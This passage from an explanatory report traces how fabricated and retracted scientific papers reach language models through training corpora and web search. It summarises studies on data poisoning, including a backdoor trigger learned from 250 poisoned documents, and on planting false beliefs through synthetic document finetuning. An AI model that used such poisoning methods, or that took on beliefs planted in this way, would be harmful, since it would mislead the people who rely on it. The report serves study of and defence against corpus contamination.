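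None of these checks uses a paper's retraction status, though the developers may have removed some retracted papers through steps they did not write up. Checking for retractions is not especially hard for arXiv papers, because arXiv's records mark withdrawn ones, and the training data for at least one small model excluded them. It is harder for PDFs from a crawl, which may have lost the identifier needed to match them to a list of retractions.

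A filter that removed every retracted paper would still miss most of the suspected paper-mill papers that Richardson and colleagues found in OpenAlex, because journals had retracted fewer than a third of them.

K2-V2's pipeline gives some accidental protection against a different fault, invented references, because it strips the reference lists from arXiv papers. This removes most of the details of an invented reference from those papers, but leaves the sentence that relied on it without a source anyone could check.

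Outsiders know much less about the most widely used models. According to Snoswell and colleagues, OpenAI and many other developers refuse to describe their training data precisely. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat different kinds of web page, found that some developers gave no account of their filtering, and that others, including several prominent ones, mentioned quality filters but did not describe them in enough detail to reproduce. Outsiders therefore have no direct way to tell whether a leading developer removes every paper in Retraction Watch's database or none of them.

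### Why retractions rarely catch up

A retraction changes the journal's record but not the copies already in repositories, on authors' homepages and in downloaded datasets. The S2ORC release that SciTBERT used dates from March 2026, and IEEE retracted 1,417 conference papers in October. If any of those papers are in the release, they will stay there unmarked until somebody edits it.

The retraction notice is also usually a separate document, though journals often add a label to the article's web page or a watermark to the PDF as well. A training pipeline can easily lose these markings. SciTBERT, for instance, takes only the body text of the S2ORC papers, which would leave out a warning in the title. If the notice enters the corpus, it is one short text among billions, and the model has to connect it to a paper that it may have processed much earlier in training. *Do Large Language Models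 know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that three models working offline denied more than 80% of the retractions they were asked about.

Delays in retraction also make filtering harder. Bless and colleagues' data showed that retractions often come more than a year after publication, and a developer who collects data before a paper is retracted cannot use the retraction notice to exclude it. After training, the paper's influence is spread across the model's weights, and the developer cannot simply delete it. The usual remedy is to train the next model on cleaner data.

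People may repeat a paper's claims before the journal retracts it. Retraction Watch describes a chemistry paper that Russian state media and science outlets covered when it came out. The journal retracted it four years later over duplicated images and repeating patterns in the data, though two of the authors maintain that the conclusions are valid. The outlets never mentioned the retraction.

Official documents also cite such work. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 publications from an authorship-for-sale network that investigators identified in 2022. She found 57 of them cited in policy documents, 12 in clinical guidelines and 480 in patents. Many other texts can therefore repeat a paper's claims, though these figures don't count false claims. SciTBERT and the Common Pile both include patents, and the Common Pile also includes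 US government documents. Removing a bad paper from such a corpus would still leave every document that relied on it.

### A nonsense phrase in print and in models

The best-documented case of an error moving between papers and models is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that began with a misread page from the 1950s. The term appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, and became more common in the 2020s.

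In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater and commented on PubPeer, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, found more examples on Google Scholar and suggested that the phrase came from a badly scanned 1959 article. The wastewater paper's title also matched a Farsi advertisement for authorship on the messaging service Telegram. Springer Nature, the paper's publisher, retracted it in 2024, citing compromised peer review among other problems. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. Elsevier first defended its use in one of them as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

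Snoswell and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 an excerpt from one of the original articles. The model was 2.2 times as likely to continue with the nonsense phrase as with the next most likely alternative.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it cannot have supplied the phrase to the papers of 2017 and 2019. The 2024 retraction came at least four years after GPT-3 learned the phrase, too late to keep it out of the model. The claim that the phrase passed from digitised text into the model is therefore well supported. Model output may also have introduced the phrase into papers of the 2020s, but a Farsi mistranslation or copying from earlier papers would produce the same phrase.

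Snoswell and colleagues note that if a developer deleted every document that contains the phrase, this would also remove articles like theirs, which explain that the term is nonsense. This method also works only for errors already found, and most false claims in mill papers do not use such a distinctive phrase.

### Invented authors on Zenodo

In *The Ghost Couple* (June 2026), Brzozowski and Chung reported a much more deliberate attempt to enter the scientific record. They first asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts, and found that the models reuse the same names. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and "Aris Thorne" in 93% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some names also tend to appear together, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Each test used only 30 prompts, which is enough to find a dominant name but not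 to measure its frequency precisely.

The pair then searched for these names in academic databases. The results included papers from two apparently non-existent publications, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They looked up both journals on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Maiberg (2026) explains in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account can upload a document there and receive a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that scholars use to refer to a paper. A document can therefore have a DOI even if nobody has reviewed it.

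The search returned 1,661 records. Six were papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 had Zenodo DOIs and listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the registration agency's timestamps showed that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. There were one or two uploads a month through 2025, then 991 in March 2026. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although nobody had yet searched for her name.

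Researchers often archive papers years after publication, but they normally link to the publisher's version, and none of the 1,655 records did. Neither journal appears in Crossref, the main register of journal articles. Both have working websites, but the DOIs listed there lead nowhere, and the serial number belongs to an unrelated Chinese journal. Together with the burst of uploads, this makes an innocent explanation very unlikely. Brzozowski and Chung counted papers with a false origin. They studied invented identities and did not check the papers' scientific claims, so the number of false results is unknown.

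As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 fake records. A corpus that takes its papers only from Semantic Scholar would therefore have missed them, even if none of its later filters could recognise them as fake. But most of the records were only one or two months old, and it isn't clear whether Semantic Scholar had rejected them or hadn't processed them yet. It has indexed other papers with invented authors, including two that Brzozowski and Chung found by "Elara Voss", a name that GPT models often generate. A crawler like Olmo 3's, which looks for PDFs in paper repositories, could also collect the files without going through Semantic Scholar.

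If an index did admit the records, their false dates could cause further errors. Each model in the SciTBERT family is meant to learn only from text published up to a certain year, based on the publication years in Semantic Scholar's database. A paper written in 2026 but dated 2020 would end up in the training data of a model meant to exclude everything after 2020. A developer who tried to avoid machine-written papers by using only those dated before ChatGPT's release would also include it by mistake.

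ResearchGate had fewer defences. Brzozowski and Chung found 436 records there with names that models tend to produce. The number of pages on which these surnames appeared together began to rise sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 a month in April 2026, while the number for a comparison group of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month. One profile listed 35 papers on subjects as unrelated as oil refining and medical imaging. Google Scholar indexes ResearchGate, so papers like these can appear in a literature search.

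### How false citations affect search

To reach a model through search, a fabricated paper must be indexed and also rank near the top, because a model usually reads only a few results. Google Scholar uses citations as one of its ranking signals, and citations can be bought, as Ibrahim and colleagues showed by purchasing 50. The Scientist describes another method, in which somebody posted plagiarised preprints under invented names, apparently to increase the citation counts of researchers cited in them. The researchers who benefited most deny any involvement.

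A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026 suggests that mills manipulate citations on a large scale. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his colleagues applied the detector from the *BMJ* cancer study to 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact cancer journals. It flagged 4,085 of them (12.3%), China Science Daily reported in July, when the study was still a preprint. *Nature Cancer* was the only journal with no flagged papers. Within one to three years of publication, the flagged papers had received 50% to 100% more citations than the others but had fewer readers and online visits, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026).

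Fashionable topics could explain part of the difference, since they attract both mills and honest citations, but they should also attract readers, and these papers had unusually few. The flagged papers also tended to cite one another. Barnett thinks that mills cite their earlier products and that customers pay for the citations along with the paper. In the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research*, flagged papers may have raised the two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% a year, which also makes the journal's honest papers look more influential.

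Adam Day of Clear Skies objected that the detector is known to flag genuine papers. At the higher of the two false-alarm rates measured for the *BMJ* study, about 1,300 of the 4,085 papers would be genuine. Barnett accepts that some are genuine but says the sample is large enough for the overall pattern to hold. He is probably right about the direction of the effect, because if the genuine papers were cited about as often as usual, including them would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

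The extra citations matter most in a paper's first few years, because the gap later narrows. A search engine that favours recent, highly cited work would be especially easy to mislead. Barnett's team did not test any search engine or AI model, so the effect on what models retrieve is inferred from how ranking works.

### Model output in training data

Machine-written papers and their invented authors can also enter the training data of later models when someone posts the papers online and a crawler collects them. Each time a model repeats a false claim in a new paper, the claim gains another document that looks like independent support.

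Researchers have observed parts of this loop separately. In the work that led to the Ghost Couple study, Brzozowski and colleagues examined models further trained on text written by Claude and recovered the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", which Claude used to generate often, in five unrelated subject areas. The quirk had passed from Claude's output into the other models' weights. Those models were deliberately trained on generated text, however, and a few uploads on Zenodo would have a much weaker effect on a model trained on the whole web.

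Brzozowski told Maiberg that the names may soon stop identifying which model wrote a text, because pages containing them are now entering the training data of every developer that scrapes the web. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet traced a false scientific claim from a model's output into training data and back into a model's output.

Developers can exclude generated text only if they know it is generated. Kandpal and colleagues left out datasets openly labeled as the output of language models, because the legal status of such text was uncertain. But they included papers from arXiv, where an author may not disclose that a model wrote the manuscript.

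### The share of a corpus and the share of a topic

Fabricated papers make up a tiny part of what a model reads. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that all of the 400,000 suspected mill papers from 2000 to 2022 entered a corpus, at about 6,700 tokens each:

400,000 × 6,700 ≈ 2.7 billion tokens

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.018%, or about one token in 5,600. Developers often repeat scientific text because they consider it valuable, but if every paper appeared three times, the share would still be only about 0.05%.

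Fabricated papers can make up a large share of the literature on a narrow question even when they are a tiny share of the training corpus. If 60 papers discuss whether a particular small RNA molecule slows the growth of liver tumours, and 15 of them are fabricated, those 15 are 25% of the literature on the question, although their 100,000 or so tokens are less than a hundred-millionth of the corpus.

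The second figure matters more for what a model learns, because the model is trained to predict text in context. When it predicts the next words of a sentence about this molecule and liver tumours, the most useful guide is other text about the same subject. Recipes and computer code make up far more of the corpus, but they contain no evidence about the molecule that could counter the fabricated papers. Adding another trillion tokens of unrelated text would reduce the fabricated share of the whole corpus but leave the 25% unchanged.

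The probability that the model will get the answer wrong may differ from 25%. If the 15 fabricated papers report different results, as they might when each customer wanted something new, they partly cancel out. If they all report that the molecule slows tumours while the 45 sound papers mention the question only in passing, the fabricated papers' influence could be much greater than a quarter. Textbooks and review articles also affect the answer, and they may correct the fabricated result or repeat it.

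## What false documents in training do to a model's beliefs

Most experiments that plant false beliefs in models come from AI safety research, where developers sometimes want a model to believe something false, such as that nobody is testing it. The results apply to paper mills to the extent that mill papers resemble the false documents used in the experiments.

### Three tests of belief

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough tests. It measures belief depth, or how much a planted claim behaves like real knowledge, by looking for three properties.

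The first is generality, meaning the model uses the claim in related tasks. One planted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The team asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run.

Robustness means the claim survives a challenge. To test this, the team told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

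The last property is that the model represents the planted claim internally as it represents true statements. When a model reads a sentence, it produces numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using only these numbers. If a probe trained on ordinary facts classifies the planted claim as true, the model represents the claim like real knowledge. This test helps distinguish belief from pretence, because a model could act as if a claim were true while representing it as false.

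### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to plant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, training a separate copy on each one. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, and another model turned these into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages because a model trained only on the false documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

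The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Did a strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Frequent | Survived | No |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Frequent | Survived | In two of five cases |
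| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Frequent | Mostly survived | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less frequent | Often failed | Yes |

The recent events are the weakest evidence, because the model often favoured the false version even before it was trained on the false documents. The team had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions seemed more likely. The technical falsehoods are more informative, and they resemble what a fabricated paper might report.

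One planted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The documents credited this discovery to an invented scholar, "Dr. Elena Marconi". When a user asked the trained model to improve a trading algorithm, it built the effect into its plan and cited Marconi's 2018 research as the basis. The user had hinted at the idea by mentioning that traders cluster around certain percentages, but had not mentioned Marconi.

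Belief in blatant falsehoods broke down under some tests. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single question is therefore a poor measure of what such a model believes.

Giving the model more time to reason made little difference. The team planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and prompted it to examine its beliefs for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. Beyond that length it mostly repeated itself, so the experiment does not show whether current models, which can reason usefully for much longer, would find the contradiction.

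Ordinary probes classified most of the planted claims as true, except for the blatant ones. For the harder test, listed in the table as the strict probe, the team planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate planted falsehoods from truths. Even these probes could not detect the most plausible falsehoods. When they did detect a falsehood, the model did not necessarily disbelieve it, because the probe may have picked up on a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words expressing surprise.

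Training changed the model more deeply than stating the false claim in its instructions, which the team tried for comparison. When the claim was only in its instructions, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

### What makes a false claim take hold

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents and found that models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 of them, or one to five million tokens. Blatantly false claims needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents several times worked about as well. But for one blatantly false claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000, with the same total amount of training, lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

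Models trained on 40,000 documents from many different prompts were much more likely to use the claim in related tasks than models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one text. Their answers to direct questions differed little. A claim that appears in many contexts seems to become connected to more of what the model knows.

The documents also had to be clear and consistent. The team's first documents were vague, contradicted one another and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making them state the claim directly and agree with one another substantially strengthened the model's belief in it. Making them look more realistic had much less effect.

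The apparent authority of a source had surprisingly little effect on belief. The models believed the claims about equally whether the team's documents credited them to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways.

The best predictor of how strongly a model believed a planted claim was the probability it gave to the false answer before training on the false documents. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Across several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

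### Warning labels and retractions

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models discount documents marked as false by putting a warning at the top of every synthetic document. One version explained that somebody had inserted the document to make models believe something false, and another also listed the false statements. Both warnings weakened belief in blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Labeling retracted papers may therefore not be enough to make them safe to leave in a training corpus.

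The models could understand the warnings. When the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models found the warning and said the documents were false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, and training on them still changed its beliefs. A model apparently doesn't apply its judgement about a document's reliability while learning to predict its text, or applies it too weakly to matter.

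One method did prevent belief, which was to train the model on conversations in which its instructions called the claim false and told it to pretend the claim was true. Without those instructions, the model went back to the truth. Journals do not publish retracted papers in that form, so the ordinary warnings are the closer comparison.

This is a good reason to delete retracted papers from a corpus instead of labelling them. But the experiment was harsher than real life, because it used thousands of labelled documents repeating one claim and none with arguments for the truth.

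Thelwall tested whether three already trained models, GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1, could identify papers that journals had retracted. The 161 retracted articles in the test had attracted a lot of attention on social media. They were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so there was a good chance that the data included news of the retractions. Working offline from titles and abstracts, the models missed between 82% and 88% of the retractions.

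The few correct answers were more than luck, because all three models identified the same 14 retractions, and independent guesses at the same rates would have produced fewer than one such overlap. But the models often gave the wrong reasons. Gemma 3 correctly labelled a paper on superconductivity as retracted, then attributed this to "data fabrication", which the official notice does not mention. In many of the other cases, the models answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if they had used only the text provided.

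The models rarely reported that an unretracted article had been retracted. Thelwall also gave them the full texts of 34,070 articles from eight journals, nearly all of them unretracted, and got 55 false reports of retraction in about 49,000 usable answers. Three of the articles had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models detected this in eight of nine attempts. They could therefore recognize a retraction label in the text they were given, even though they had retained few of the retractions reported before their training data ended.

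These models could not judge the papers for themselves either. When Thelwall asked them whether each article contained "clear errors" in its methods, they answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of articles, depending on the model and the journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles and found that some of the supposed errors did not exist and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two looked like plausible flaws. A developer who used these models to remove unsound papers would have thrown away most of the literature. The best current models may judge papers much better, but a well-written fabrication might have no errors for them to find.

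### How few documents can matter

Half of the training documents in Slocum and colleagues' main experiment were false. Alber and colleagues tested a far smaller share in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They put machine-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a public training corpus. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The false claims took up about 2,000 articles.

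TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information. A model trained on clean data also makes medical mistakes, so the increase over that model's error rate is a better measure of the damage. TechSpot also reports that the misinformation led to more harmful answers on medical subjects the false articles had not covered.

The affected models scored as well as before on common benchmarks, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so a developer could train on false medical papers and see nothing wrong in the scores. Alber and colleagues therefore built a tool that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its warnings were correct. Such a tool can only help with subjects that the database covers, and obscure molecules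 are less likely to be in it than vaccines.

Alber and colleagues assumed that the number of false articles would have to grow with the corpus, and estimated that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000. Later in 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that kind of assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on up to 20 times more clean text, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

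The documents trained models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A trigger like this is easier to learn than a false belief, because the phrase does not appear in the clean text and so nothing there contradicts the behaviour. A false claim about a vaccine, however, is contradicted by many accurate documents about that vaccine. The figure of 250 therefore cannot be used to estimate how many fabricated papers it takes to change a belief.

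The experiment shows that a large amount of unrelated text gives little protection. This supports the view that fabricated papers' share of the literature on a question matters more than their share of the whole corpus. If only fabricated papers address an obscure question, that question more closely resembles the experiment's trigger, because nothing else in the corpus contradicts those papers.

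Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment with a different trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An older study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), came closer to planting a belief. Without any trigger, the poisoned models favoured a chosen answer when users asked them to compare two products or two facts, and the bias remained after post-training.

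### How models settle conflicts between sources

Real training data usually contain both true and false statements. A model might favor the more frequent claim, or the one whose source looks more reliable.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on text about 52 established facts, such as the atomic number of gold. The text stated each fact in many styles, from social media posts to academic prose. They varied the share of statements that were false to measure the effect of frequency.

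| Share of false statements | Share of false answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

False statements had less than proportional influence when they were in the minority, probably in part because the models had already learned the facts. But when true and false statements were equally common, true answers were only modestly more frequent than false ones, since roughly another 30% of answers matched neither version. Models also tended to switch suddenly after holding the same position through a long stretch of training.

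In a narrow literature where a quarter of the papers are fabricated, these figures suggest, very roughly, that a model would give a false answer perhaps 15% of the time. The rate would be higher for an obscure molecule, because the model has no earlier knowledge of it, and lower if the fabricated papers disagree with one another.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines the role of disagreement. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A share of 50% would mean the model had no preference.

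A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% when the errors were random. The share was 48.8% when the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, so the model did not favour the truth in that case. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case. It seems that random errors partly cancel out, while a model can learn a consistent falsehood about as readily as the truth. Krestnikov tried twice to establish the reason and failed. The tendency also has known exceptions, since one of the consistent rules lost to the correct solutions.

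The style of training documents also affects a model's beliefs. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. After training on both versions, LLaMA 2 7B preferred details from scientific reports to those from social media posts 59% of the time, and to those from novels 62% of the time. It also preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text. In a separate test on another family of models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style.

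Li and colleagues think that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their training data. They created two groups of fictitious newspapers and had other documents corroborate one group more often. The model then favoured that group on new questions too. If they are right, a model is more likely to believe a fabricated paper when it copies the style of genuine papers, because the genuine papers are accurate. The effect might be weaker for a paper full of tortured phrases, as it was for misspelled text.

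This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that famous names made no difference. The two results are compatible if models respond more to a document's style than to the people it cites, and Slocum and colleagues did find some loss of belief when they removed the technical language. They also didn't systematically include documents that contradicted their own, whereas Li and colleagues set each version against an equal number of conflicting documents.

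Repetition can outweigh a source's credibility, at least in documents that a model reads in its prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. The same may not hold in training, though Churina and colleagues' results also suggest that repetition matters. Paper mills that sell many formal papers with the same message combine repetition with the appearance of a credible source.

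### Tests on newer models

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that a model can give a false answer almost every time and still rarely act on it. They trained eight models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

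The team then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and used a fixed rule to choose one of eight cities from the answers. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with matching models trained on true statements. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 2.7%.

Slocum and colleagues' work suggests two reasons for the gap. The statements were short and repetitive, and repetitive text produces shallow belief. They were also blatantly false, and a model that has learned a great deal about Paris can arrive at the right city in many ways.

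Training on false statements also caused other errors in the game. Gemma 2 9B picked the correct capital 88.1% of the time after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones. In most of the extra mistakes, it chose a city that the false statements had never named as the capital. A mixture of true and false beliefs can lead to a third answer that is also wrong. Some models also made worse choices about countries whose capitals they still named correctly. Testing a model only on the planted falsehood would therefore miss some of the harm.

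Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The team trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages based on the posts, mixed with other text, and gave it 12 prompts about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson.

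Across three training runs on the original posts, 15 of the model's 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. It was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine. The count ranged from 2 to 8 of the 12 answers in each run, so the exact rate is uncertain. The models often repeated the arson story without the number 183.

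A model that comes to believe planted claims may also become worse at other judgements. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 25 false claims, with 10,000 synthetic documents each. The copies scored about the same as the original on three standard tests of ability, but became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that does not exist. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists damaged capabilities and narrowness among the known drawbacks of synthetic document finetuning. Some of the effects measured in these experiments may therefore come from concentrated training on one subject, and would not occur with a normal corpus.

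Training a model on many documents does not guarantee that its behaviour will change. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 synthetic documents about AI behaviour did not prevent the later misbehaviour they were meant to prevent.

### From planted documents to paper mills

None of these experiments trained a model on real paper-mill papers. The most obvious difference between the experimental documents and mill papers is the number per claim. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, equal to a tenth of the number of suspected mill papers from 2000 to 2022. Belief usually appeared at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but even that would be an extraordinary number of papers about one molecule and one disease.

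Real papers are longer than synthetic documents, so fewer would be needed to reach the same one to five million tokens. At about 6,700 tokens each, it would take 150 to 750 papers. But a research paper spends most of its length on methods and background instead of repeating its claim throughout, as a synthetic document does. Few paper-mill results are likely to appear in even 150 papers, because customers want their own topics.

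Many mill papers are also poorly suited to changing a model's beliefs. Vague documents produced weak beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, and the conference papers that IEEE retracted reportedly consist largely of generic text. Sound papers contradict some of the false claims, and a model rarely adopts a false claim that makes up a tenth of what it reads on a question. Most individual fabricated results therefore probably have little effect on what models believe, though a model might still repeat one if a question closely matches the paper.

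The model learned false claims most easily when they were plausible, and paper mills produce plausible claims by copying the pattern of established findings. If a claim is about an obscure molecule, there may be no sound study that contradicts it. Researchers who try to confirm such a result and fail may never publish, so the fabricated paper can be the only one on the subject in a model's training data.

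The larger risk may be the outline that thousands of mill papers share, in which a small RNA molecule promotes a cancer and doctors could use it for diagnosis or treatment. The molecules and cancers differ, so no specific claim is repeated often enough for a model to believe it. But the outline is repeated constantly, in varied documents with a formal style, and those are conditions under which models adopted false claims in the experiments. A model could learn that such molecules usually matter in cancer, just as the bushfire model kept the arson story but not the number. This is an inference, and some of these molecules do matter in cancer.

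Researchers could test what a model learns from fabricated papers by training two models on the same open corpus. For one model, they would replace the cancer papers flagged by the *BMJ* study's detector with unflagged papers on similar subjects, so that both models train on the same amount of cancer research. If models learn specific falsehoods from fabricated papers, only the model trained on the flagged papers should assert the claims in them. If models learn a general story, that model should also be too confident about RNA molecules that nobody has studied.

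A version of this experiment that uses less compute would test existing models instead of training new ones. Researchers could collect claims that appear only in retracted papers, write matching claims about other molecules that no paper has made, and ask the models to rate how likely each claim is. If the models rated the retracted claims as more likely, they would have learned something from the papers. Equal ratings that were too high for both sets would be better explained by the story that both sets share.

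## What happens when a model looks up a fabricated source

A model with web access can repeat a fabricated source that was never in its training data. In the training experiments, models usually needed thousands of documents to adopt a false claim. But a search returns only a few results, so one false document can be enough if it ranks near the top and no other result contradicts it.

A fabricated source also affects answers faster through search than through training, and the effect is easier to undo. A page can change answers as soon as a search engine indexes it, while a new model takes months to train and release. If the page disappears or the search tool starts to exclude it, the next answer may be correct. A retrieved claim may also affect the model less strongly than one learned in training, as false claims did in Slocum and colleagues' tests when they appeared only in the model's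 instructions.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the disease bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. The disease supposedly causes sore, discoloured eyelids in people exposed to blue light from screens. The first blog post about it appeared in mid-March 2024, and two preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May.

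The name of the preprints' lead author translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. At least one of the preprints stated that it was entirely made up. Even so, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. The first preprint was at most a few days old by then, so some of these answers may have relied on the blog posts alone.

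Patients who only described their symptoms were less likely to be told about the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned her screen use. A viral thread later claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with it, but the newsletter aicentral traced that number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of any kind ChatGPT receives in a day.

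The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, was published in *Cureus* that November, and one sentence in it described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. Their measurements did not depend on that sentence. But they found that patients with darker circles spent more time looking at screens, so a person reading the paper or a model retrieving it would find the invented disease near a result that seemed to support it.

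*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after an inquiry from *Nature*, which reported the experiment a week later. The preprint server has since taken down both preprints.

### Learned or looked up?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment with model training in mind. She knew that developers build their training corpora largely from Common Crawl, and she thought the blog posts were more likely to be included than the preprints. But chatbots can also search the web, so their answers alone do not show whether the claim came from training data or from a search.

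The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from search rather than training. Copilot and Gemini described the disease within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers normally stop collecting training data months before they release a model. There were also only four documents, far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple trigger. This is weaker evidence, because a model can sometimes memorise a rare word from very little text. By 2025, new models could have learned the claim in training.

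The most direct way to test whether a model learned a fabricated claim in training or looked it up is to switch off web access and ask again, as Thelwall did when he tested models on retractions. Nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests eyelids or blue light, so a model that mentioned both while offline would almost certainly have learned them. A citation is weaker evidence, because a chatbot that links to the preprint has clearly retrieved it but may have done so to support something it had already learned.

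Removing the preprints and seeing whether the answers change would no longer settle the matter. Several chatbots started to give corrected answers after *Nature*'s article. They may have found the news coverage by searching the web, or their developers may have added a correction by hand. An offline test of a 2026 model would also be hard to interpret, because its training data might include both the fake papers and the articles exposing them.

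The route matters because blocking the page would correct a chatbot that looked the claim up, but not one that had learned it.

### The Pravda network and data voids

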